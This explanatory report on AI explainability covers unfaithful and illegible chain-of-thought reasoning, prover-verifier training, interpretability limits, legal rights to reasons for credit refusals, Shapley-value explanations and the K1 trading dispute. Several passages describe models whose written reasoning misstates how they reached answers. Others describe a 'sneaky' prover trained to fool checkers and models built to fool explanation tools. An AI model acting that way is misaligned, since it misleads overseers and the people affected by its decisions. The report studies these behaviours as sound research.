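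Jose and nostalgebraist disagree less than they first appeared to about whether the unreadable text helps the model. On the questions where Targon's copy had been least legible, it got 78% wrong and Novita's copy got 48% wrong, so nostalgebraist concluded that the gibberish was not helping. Jose objected that unreadable reasoning might help a model, but less than readable reasoning would. Nostalgebraist agreed, and had not tested whether the gibberish was better than stopping early. Jose's cut-off experiment doesn't settle the question either, because stopping early also leaves the model with less reasoning of any kind. A better test would also remove an equal amount of readable text and compare the drop in accuracy.

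A model's written reasoning may help it reach an answer yet have no hidden meaning to decode. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. It also reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares the text to words that a person mumbles to jog their memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and says the company's model reasons as a human would.

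Illegible reasoning is also hard to measure. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports trouble reproducing illegible text in open models and describes the limits of using AI models as judges. Jose had also heard from others that the grader scored some text badly only because it was hard to follow.

Faulty hosting cannot explain every case. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, including the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions," that was found during an outside evaluation by the research group METR. The blogger who defended R1 says that OpenAI's o3 typically becomes unintelligible on the same science questions. However, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes current models' reasoning as "generally interpretable" and easy to monitor.

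OpenAI has also committed not to train its frontier models' chains of thought directly. A model trained that way may learn to write whatever reads well to the grader while something else determines its answer. Developers therefore have no easy way to stop the reasoning from drifting into unreadable text, because training it to stay readable could make it less truthful.

Most customers cannot check any of this. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. A bank that buys access to one of these models may therefore see only a summary.

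### Readable working that misstates where the answer came from

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, measure two separate properties, legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and completeness (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). A text could have both and still be unfaithful, as when a student guesses an answer and then writes out a textbook solution.

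*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and traced which internal features led to the answer. Some features calculated, while others worked like entries in a lookup table, such as "add something near 36 to something near 60". When they asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. This description is easy to read and would give the right answer, but it leaves out the lookup features.

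In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same fault in ordinary questions, without planting hints or editing the model's text. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", so that exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. Fifteen current models, and one earlier-stage model for comparison, each answered every question ten times.

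In one pair of questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. It correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It also wrongly answered no to the second in 126 of 200 attempts, arguing in one of them that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, and only comparing them reveals that something other than the stated geography was influencing the answers.

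Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was much more accurate on one version than the other and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell after the researchers removed ambiguous questions.

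Some unfaithful pairs may occur because different wording leads a model to recall different facts, from which it then reasons honestly. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed its facts but not its line of argument. But in the typical model, 18% of unfaithful pairs involved a change of argument with the same facts, which differences in recall cannot explain. A low rate of unfaithful pairs also doesn't show that a model's reasoning is faithful, because the test detects only unfaithfulness that makes a model contradict itself and would miss a hidden reason that the model applied consistently.

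In a second experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues looked at correct answers to 215 problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition. They searched for steps that were clearly illogical and essential to the stated argument, but that the model did not admit were illogical. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one example for n = 2, found that it failed, and claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is right, but the working contains no such examination. In a fresh conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

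A mathematician who rejected that solution for its missing proof would have been right that the argument was flawed, but would have rejected a correct answer. Flawed reasoning is therefore a weaker reason to override a model than it seems, though it is a good reason to ask for another check. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are better for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying correct ones. Newer models have since surpassed the models they tested, and may misreport their reasoning less often, since models that reasoned at length did better in both experiments.

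How much faithfulness matters depends on the decision. A valid written proof establishes its theorem even if the model found the theorem some other way. But when a lender explains a refusal by citing an applicant's low income, the income may be low even though something else caused the refusal. In that case, an official who passed the explanation to a court would be misstating the reason for the refusal, even though the fact cited was true.

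### Whether a reader can tell which steps matter

A reviewer with limited time needs to know which parts of a long chain of thought deserve attention. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, had the model continue 50 times from each, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as important if including it changed that rate.

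In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark, about the problem set-up, made no difference. The second, about the position of point A, uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability of a correct answer from about 52% to 94%. The wording of the two remarks does not indicate which one mattered. AI judges that read only the text found the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was achievable. Special training brought a judge close to the achievable level on wrong answers but helped much less on right ones. The text is therefore least informative when the model is right and a reviewer is deciding whether to trust it.

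This measure differs from logical importance. If the model would almost always have written a step anyway, including it changes almost nothing. The step then scores near zero, even if the argument would fail without it. A reviewer checking the argument still has to check such steps.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests whether weaker readers can use a stronger model's reasoning. The study used about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. Two much smaller models received the opening portion of each chain and tried to finish the problem. If the reasoning is useful to a weaker reader, the small models should start answering correctly well before they have seen the whole chain.

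Explanations from more accurate models tended to be slightly less useful to the small models, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve, at 81%, but came eleventh for usefulness. There were large exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which came third for accuracy and first for usefulness. A capable model therefore need not be hard to follow. The readers were AI models, and a person might find different explanations helpful.

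### Training a model to write checkable answers

The trade-off between accuracy and readability was visible before the first reasoning models went on sale. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI to solve school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI reported that human checkers, given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones.

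Kirchner and colleagues then tried training the model to write solutions that could be checked. They set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it plays a "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the process repeats.

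The game has two aims, taken from the theory of interactive proofs. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that such a prover could produce. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a stable outcome of an idealised version of the game has both properties, which real models only approximate.

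Over successive rounds of training, human checkers became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small verifier had checked solutions during training. They also seemed to become worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, but this result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. A method that teaches a model to convince checkers honestly can therefore also produce a model that is good at fooling them.

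Making a model's solutions checkable lowered its accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the checkable model's accuracy at 60%, against 80% for the one trained only to be correct. They tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The solver alone scored 57.0% on their test and the two models together scored 56.9%, while their version of the original method scored 22.3%.

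Kim and Lee call their translator faithful only in the sense that its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. The translator may reach that answer by a completely different argument. This hardly matters for a maths problem, because a reader can check the new argument on its merits. For a decision about a loan or a military target, the new argument would be a post hoc explanation from a model trained to be convincing. Kim and Lee also used small models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

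In all these experiments, the trainers used known right answers to reward the prover and teach the verifier. Such answers are easy to get for school maths problems, but nobody has a comparable set showing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a situation closer to ordinary review, in which a person questions a finished model and may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

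### How far interpretability tools can fill the gap

If a model's account of its reasoning is unreliable, researchers can try to examine the computation directly. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59 with an attribution graph, a map of which internal features influenced one another and the output. The graph revealed an omission in the model's account that readers could not have found from the text alone. Arcuschin and colleagues used probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, and found that the model's lean towards yes or no was partly present before it wrote any reasoning.

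Such tools can therefore show that a particular account is incomplete, but showing that one is complete is much harder, because the tools would have to capture everything that influenced the answer. When Anthropic presented its attribution graphs in March 2025, it said that they captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts. It also said that understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, far shorter than a loan file or an intelligence report, took a few hours of human effort. In the 2026 version of their paper, Arcuschin and colleagues still could not fully explain the mechanism behind the unfaithful answers they found.

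A graph or a probe also simplifies the model and can mislead, so someone has to test it, for example by changing a feature inside the model and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. Such tests require access to the model's internals, which the developer has and its customers usually lack. In 2026 these tools are useful for investigating a suspicion about a model, but they cannot certify the reasoning behind each of an institution's decisions. Attribution methods for credit models take much less computation, but they only score how much each input contributed.

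### Yampolskiy's two claims

Better tools may not be enough if some decisions cannot be explained even in principle. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued that advanced AI systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately (unexplainability). He also argued that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations such systems can give (incomprehensibility).

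Yampolskiy's argument for unexplainability starts from the size of neural networks. A fully accurate explanation of a network's decision would have to include everything that contributed to it, which means the network itself. He argues that any explanation short enough for a person to follow leaves something out, so it is not fully accurate.

An incomplete explanation can still be accurate. The statement "The bank would have approved this application if the income had been £5,000 higher" omits almost everything about the model, but it can be exactly true, and the bank can test it by changing the income and running the model again. Even a complete explanation of a large model can be short, since a network with a million parameters might do nothing but add two numbers.

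A counting argument gives unexplainability firmer support. If a lender knows 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible applicants. A rule must accept or refuse each of them, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. Fewer than 2^1,048,566 descriptions are shorter than 1,048,566 binary digits, or about 130,000 characters of text. Fewer than one rule in a thousand can therefore have an exact description that short, so almost all possible rules have no brief and exact explanation.

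But a lender would never use most of these rules. A rule with no pattern cannot be learned from examples, because the decisions for some applicants give no information about the decisions for others. A model that predicts well on new cases relies on some regularity, which allows a shorter description, though perhaps not one short enough for a person to follow. Even a very long rule may decide a particular case for a short reason, such as a conviction for fraud. The counting argument proves that rules without short explanations exist, but it does not show whether any system in use depends on one.

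Yampolskiy's claim of incomprehensibility is plainly true for readers with a deadline, such as the people who certified the Riemann proof. But he means that no person could ever understand some explanations. He argues for this largely from the gap in intelligence between people and advanced AI, reasoning that a less intelligent mind cannot grasp everything a more intelligent one can. This is plausible, but it is an analogy and does not identify any explanation that people could never understand. People also extend what they can understand with notation, diagrams and new concepts, and by dividing a subject among specialists.

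To prove that a decision is beyond human understanding, Yampolskiy would have to rule out every possible explanation of it, including ones nobody has thought of yet. If people can't follow one explanation, that is weak evidence that they can't understand the decision. For example, a far shorter version of the Riemann proof soon appeared, and chess grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's concepts.

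No human official meets Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy, either. An appeal court checks whether a judge's stated reasons are lawful and support the sentence, not how the judge's brain produced it. A forum can hold an institution that uses AI to a similar standard, but it should also test whether changing a stated reason would have changed the decision. This is easier to test on a model than on a judge, because the institution can run the same case through the model again with one fact changed.

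## A refused loan: giving reasons for a model's decision

When a lender refuses credit because of a model's prediction, European and American law both entitle the applicant to reasons. The requirements differ, but neither body of law makes an exception for complicated models. Lenders often get the reasons from software that estimates how much each fact about the applicant added to the predicted risk. Such software can give several different, defensible answers for the same refusal.

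### When a refusal is correct

A credit model predicts the chance that an applicant will default (fail to repay), and the lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk is above a set threshold. Suppose the lender earns £1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses £3,000 on one that defaults. At a risk of 25%, the expected gain (0.75 × £1,000) equals the expected loss (0.25 × £3,000), so the lender does better to refuse anyone above 25%. A refusal is correct here if it was the best decision for the lender given the information available.

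Nobody can confirm that refusing a particular applicant was correct. The lender never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so most of its evidence about the model comes from those it accepts. It could approve a random sample of applicants the model would refuse and count how many repay, but this costs money and tests the model's predictions for a group, not for any one applicant. A refused applicant can still check whether the lender had the right facts and used them lawfully, but only after learning which facts affected the decision.

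### A refused phone contract

The leading European case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, is about a phone contract, but the same rules cover loans. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, decided it in 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated CK as not creditworthy.

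CK asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. When a company makes a significant decision about someone by automated means alone, the GDPR entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more, and lost in 2019. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided this was enough, so CK took the council to court.

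The Vienna court noticed that Dun & Bradstreet's explanation contradicted the refusal, which was a worse problem than vagueness. The information the company gave CK indicated that her credit was very good, but the profile behind the refusal indicated that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The company had apparently described a different calculation from the one that produced the decision. Language models can give similarly inaccurate accounts of how they reached an answer. Here the mismatch was visible because the explanation pointed to the opposite result. If it had pointed to a refusal, CK might never have known that anything was wrong.

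An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what CK would need, including her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the exact ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the information was accurate.

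### What the court required

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It must do this even if the calculation is complex. The court reasoned that the GDPR also lets people contest an automated decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

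The CJEU suggested that a company could tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which philosophers and computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the result it gave CK differed from the result of the actual profiling.

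The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation invented after the decision. But an explanation short enough for CK to understand leaves out most of what the expert thought she needed to verify it. The ruling's treatment of trade secrets partly solves this problem. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's general rule denying access where it would compromise a trade secret. A judge may therefore be able to check an explanation that the applicant cannot verify, though the Vienna court had needed an expert to tell it what to ask for.

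Dun & Bradstreet had produced the score, but the phone operator had turned CK away, so each company could claim that the other had made the decision. The CJEU had already dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that this ruling had not settled how much information the person should receive.

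The right still depends on the decision being automated. If an employee considers the score alongside other evidence and really makes the decision, this part of the GDPR may not apply, even if the score strongly influenced the employee.

### The American duty to give specific reasons

American law on loan refusals applies to decisions by people as well as by models. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the principal reasons or explain how to get them. Lenders call the letter that does this an adverse action notice. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses a loan because of the age of the applicant's car must say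 so, even if the connection with repayment is unclear.

However, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, and the lender need not add that the residence was too short. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to be helpful. An American applicant can therefore receive a lawful notice of only a few words, without the explanation of "procedure and principles" that the CJEU requires.

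The commentary also covers lenders that combine a model with human review. If an applicant fails the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must be factors the employee reviewed. An employee therefore may not replace the model's odd-looking reason with a more natural one.

The CFPB has applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), it told lenders that they could not excuse themselves by saying their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that tick the nearest reason on a standard form. For example, if a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably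 not be specific enough, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to future income.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions reported in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* that the bureau described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The legal duty did not depend on the circulars, which only interpreted the Act and the regulation. The law firm Hudson Cook describes the notice requirements as "fully intact" in *Sharpen Your Edge*. But lenders have lost the worked examples and a clear sign that the bureau intended to enforce the duty against users of complex models.

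In April 2026 the CFPB changed another part of Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the new rule leaves adverse action notices unchanged but ends liability for "disparate impact" under the regulation. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group, such as women, more than others without adequate business justification. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn it. The NCLC says such claims remain possible under housing law and some state laws.

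This change matters for opaque models because a test for disparate impact starts by comparing outcomes between groups, which requires no understanding of the model. The new rule still forbids neutral-looking criteria that somebody designed or applied as a proxy to disadvantage a group. But that intention is hard to prove when a model has found the pattern by itself and its owner cannot describe it. Exposing discrimination then depends more on the individual notice, and a few words about length of residence are poorly suited to exposing it.

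The campaign group Better Markets has called for a stronger duty, a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, as reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Under Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). Customers can also request "meaningful human review", according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, but the law gives them no new right to sue. It exempts some organisations to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations.

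### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must document them, test their accuracy, build in logging and design them so that people can oversee them. An authority could use the resulting records to check a lender's explanation.

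Article 86 of the Act creates a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It can apply even if an employee made the final choice, so it could help applicants whose cases fall outside the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for credit scoring and similar uses to December 2027 at the latest. The GDPR right that CK relied on does not depend on this timetable.

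### How Shapley values produce reasons

Many tools that extract reasons from a credit model use Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted the idea to machine learning in a tool called SHAP. In a credit model, the participants are the facts about an applicant, and SHAP divides among them the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and a baseline.

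Suppose that an applicant uses most of the limit on their credit cards and has a short credit history. The model makes these predictions:

| Card use | Credit history | Predicted default risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Long | 10% |
| High | Long | 20% |
| Normal | Short | 14% |
| High | Short | 34% |

The applicant, in the last row, has a risk of 34%, which is 24 percentage points above the baseline of 10%. To divide these 24 points, the method adds the facts one at a time in every possible order. If card use comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 20%, and history then raises it from 20% to 34%, so card use receives 10 points and history 14. In the other order, history receives 4 points and card use 20. Each fact's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, 15 points for card use and 9 for history.

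With n facts, the value for fact i is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of facts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of facts in it, and v(S) is the predicted risk when only those facts take the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. The second is how much fact i adds to the predicted risk when it joins the facts in S. With 20 facts there are 2^20, or about a million, sets to evaluate, so practical tools take samples or use shortcuts for particular types of model.

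Shapley proved that only this method meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, facts that always have the same effect must get equal shares, a fact that never changes the result must get nothing, and when two games are added together, each fact's share must be the sum of its shares in the two games. These conditions are reasonable, but no law requires lenders to adopt them.

### Why the ranking is partly a convention

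High card use alone adds 10 points and a short history alone adds 4, but together they add 24. The extra 10 points come from the interaction between the two facts, and Shapley's method splits them equally, giving card use 15 points and history 9. If a lender always added card use first, history would get all 10 extra points and move to the top of the letter, by 14 points to 10, even though the model and the applicant were the same.

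The ranking also fails to show what would change the decision. With a refusal line at 25%, the applicant would win approval by curing either problem, because normal card use would bring the risk down to 14% and a long history would bring it down to 20%. The letter would still list card use first. The result is different at other refusal lines, although the Shapley values stay at 15 and 9 throughout:

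| Refusal line | If only card use were normal (14%) | If only history were long (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Approved | Approved |
| 15% | Approved | Refused |
| 12% | Refused | Refused |

A counterfactual explanation of the kind the CJEU suggested would capture these differences without depending on how anyone split the interaction. At the 25% line, however, two such explanations are true, so the lender has to choose one or give both. The applicant would probably prefer to hear about card use, because paying off a card is quicker than building a long credit history.

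The choice of baseline can also change the ranking, even without interactions. The CFPB's commentary allows a lender using a points-based score to compare the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for card use and 10 for history. People who only just passed average 35 and 30, so the shortfalls are 15 and 20, and history ranks first. If all applicants average 50 and 32, the shortfalls against that baseline are 30 and 22, and card use ranks first.

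Real models raise a further difficulty, because a tool needs a way to leave a fact out. It can fill the gap with values from other applicants, but this may create impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history. Or it can use values typical of similar applicants, but then it may assign part of the risk to a fact that the model doesn't use, only because that fact tends to occur with one the model does use. An American lender that put such a fact in its notice would be giving a reason that played no part in the model's score.

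A dishonest lender could exploit the artificial applicants that explanation tools create. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule when the input looked artificial. The tools then often reported the harmless rule. One test used German credit data. An authority that receives only the tool's output could miss this deception, but would have a better chance of finding it if it could run the model on real cases.

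### Tests on lending models

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation in Washington, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University on the best-known test of these tools in consumer lending. Their study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), applied products from seven technology companies, as well as open-source methods, to models that predict credit card default. One task was to find the reasons for an adverse action notice. The researchers checked whether the facts a tool identified actually affected the model's prediction for the applicant.

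Some of the tools could reliably identify such facts, even in complex models, though no tool was best at every task. The results weaken the claim that a lender with a complex model cannot comply with the American duty. But a tool only has to find facts that matter to the prediction to pass this test. Several different lists could pass, so the test cannot determine which four facts should count as the principal reasons.

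In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found that popular explanation methods often disagreed about which facts mattered most to the same prediction. Data scientists who had met such disagreements in their work mostly resolved them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. A lender could choose whichever method gives the least embarrassing reasons for refusing a loan. Requiring the lender to pick a method in advance and record the choice would make this harder.

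### Regulating lenders through limited explanations

Explanations also inform regulators, who have too little time to study every detail of every model. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), by Blattner, Spiess and Scott Nelson, models this problem mathematically. A lender chooses a prediction rule, and a regulator can absorb only a limited amount of information about it. The regulator's aims differ somewhat from the lender's. It might care more about racial disparities, for example. The regulator can restrict lenders to rules simple enough to understand completely, or allow complex rules and ask for a partial explanation.

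They show that restricting lenders to simple rules is wasteful if complex rules predict sufficiently better and the lender's and regulator's aims are not too far apart. How much the regulator gains by allowing complex rules depends on the explanation it requires. Standard explanation tools are designed to give the most accurate short summary of a model's overall behaviour, which is generally the wrong aim.

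Suppose that income and debt make a model's predicted risk vary between loan applicants with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The model also adds 10 points for the 2% of applicants who live in one neighbourhood. If neighbourhood is unrelated to income and debt, then income and debt contribute 8², or 64, to the variance, and neighbourhood contributes 0.02 × 0.98 × 10², or about 2. A summary that mentioned only income and debt would account for 97% of the variance but omit the neighbourhood effect, which a regulator concerned with discrimination most needs to see.

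Blattner, Nelson and Spiess therefore recommend explanations that focus on where the lender's interests differ from the public's, such as the facts that contribute most to a gap between groups. In their data on consumer lending, complex models regulated this way did better than simple transparent ones by both the lender's standards and the regulator's. The approach requires the regulator to know in advance what kind of misconduct to look for. It also does little for someone like CK, whose complaint was about her own score. Bank supervisors have their own rules for approving models, but those rules are not mainly about giving reasons to individual applicants.

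### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that lenders should not use opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that any separate explanation of such a model must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, who do not know that theirs is wrong. A points table that an applicant can add up by hand needs no separate explanation.

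This argument is strongest against explanations that approximate the whole model with a simpler one. A counterfactual explanation can be exactly true of an opaque model, but unlike a points table, it doesn't let the applicant see whether the model's general approach is sensible.

Lenders usually object that readable models are less accurate. Rudin replies that the difference is often negligible for well-prepared data in which each entry has a clear meaning, as in a credit file. Because default depends partly on events that no lender can foresee, such as illness, many different models may predict about equally well, and Rudin argues that a large collection of good models is likely to include a readable one. This gives lenders a reason to search for such a model, though it does not prove that one exists for every lender.

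The best-known evidence for Rudin's view in credit comes from a 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO supplied data on about 10,000 people who had applied for loans secured on their homes, and asked teams to build an opaque model and explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead, and found it about as accurate as the opaque ones they had tried. FICO gave the team a special award. However, the data contained only 23 facts about each person, which experts had chosen and defined. A large lender may have hundreds of facts about millions of people, where an opaque model has more chance of finding useful patterns.

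Opaque models have an advantage in broader comparisons. Lessmann and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring*, tested 41 methods on eight data sets. Methods that combine many models, such as random forests, tended to predict better than logistic regression, the lending industry's traditional method. Fuster and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, also found that a random forest predicted default on American mortgages better than logistic regression did. Both results are compatible with Rudin's position, because she recommends searching for the best readable model, and a standard logistic regression may fall well short of that.

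In the example of card use and credit history, a points table that added the separate effects would put the applicant's risk at 10 + 10 + 4 = 24%, just below the refusal line. If the true risk is 34%, the lender would approve a loan that it should have refused. It could correct the table with one extra line, "if both apply, add 10", and the table would still be easy to read. But 20 facts form 190 possible pairs, and nobody could follow a table with a line for each. Readable models can therefore match opaque ones when only a few interactions matter. A lender can find out whether that is the case only by building both kinds and comparing them.

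Even a small difference in accuracy is worth money. If a lender makes 100,000 loans and loses £3,000 on each default, cutting the default rate from 5.0% to 4.8% saves £600,000. The lender keeps much of that gain, while reasons that are hard to check mainly harm the people it refuses. A lender that has never built a readable model for comparison cannot tell a court how much accuracy it would have lost by using one.

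## Trading strategies that nobody can explain

An investment fund, unlike a lender, has no rejected applicants who are owed an explanation. Its opaque trading models can still be hard to check, even though it soon learns whether each trade made or lost money. Luck affects returns so much that it can take decades of results to distinguish a good strategy from a worthless one, and investors who lose money want somebody to answer for it long before then.

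### The K1 dispute

In March 2017 Raffaele Costa, the founder of the investment firm Tyndaris, had lunch in Dubai with Samathur Li Kin-kan, the son of a Hong Kong property billionaire. Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) uses court filings to reconstruct what followed. Costa described a fund that would trade entirely by AI. A supercomputer called K1 would scan news and social media, estimate investors' mood and predict the price of US stock futures (contracts tied to the later level of a share index). It would then send orders to a broker and adjust its strategy as it learned.

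Costa later showed Li simulations in which K1 made double-digit returns. According to *AI-powered investments* (2019) by Simmons & Simmons, which had read both sides' legal submissions, Li's company, VWM, wanted a fund that traded without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. K1 began trading for VWM on 19 December 2017, as Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund* reports. The account reached $2.5 billion. Li put in $250 million of his own cash and borrowed the rest from Citigroup.

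On 14 February 2018 K1 placed an order for $1.5 billion of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, after predicting that the index would rise. Official figures then showed that US inflation had risen faster than expected, and the index fell. The fall triggered the account's stop-loss, an instruction to sell a position automatically once it had lost 1.4%. The sale cost VWM $20.5 million, and within hours the index had rebounded. Li withdrew his money that month. The total loss of about $22 million was less than 1% of the account but almost 9% of Li's own cash.

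Tyndaris sued VWM in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Costa had exaggerated what K1 could do. Li said Costa had told him that K1 would use deep learning to work out a suitable stop-loss every day. Costa denied this and said he had told Li that people would set the stop-loss. Daniel Mattes, whose Austrian company 42.cx developed K1, said that the system only produced signals of investors' mood and that Tyndaris decided whether and how to act on them.

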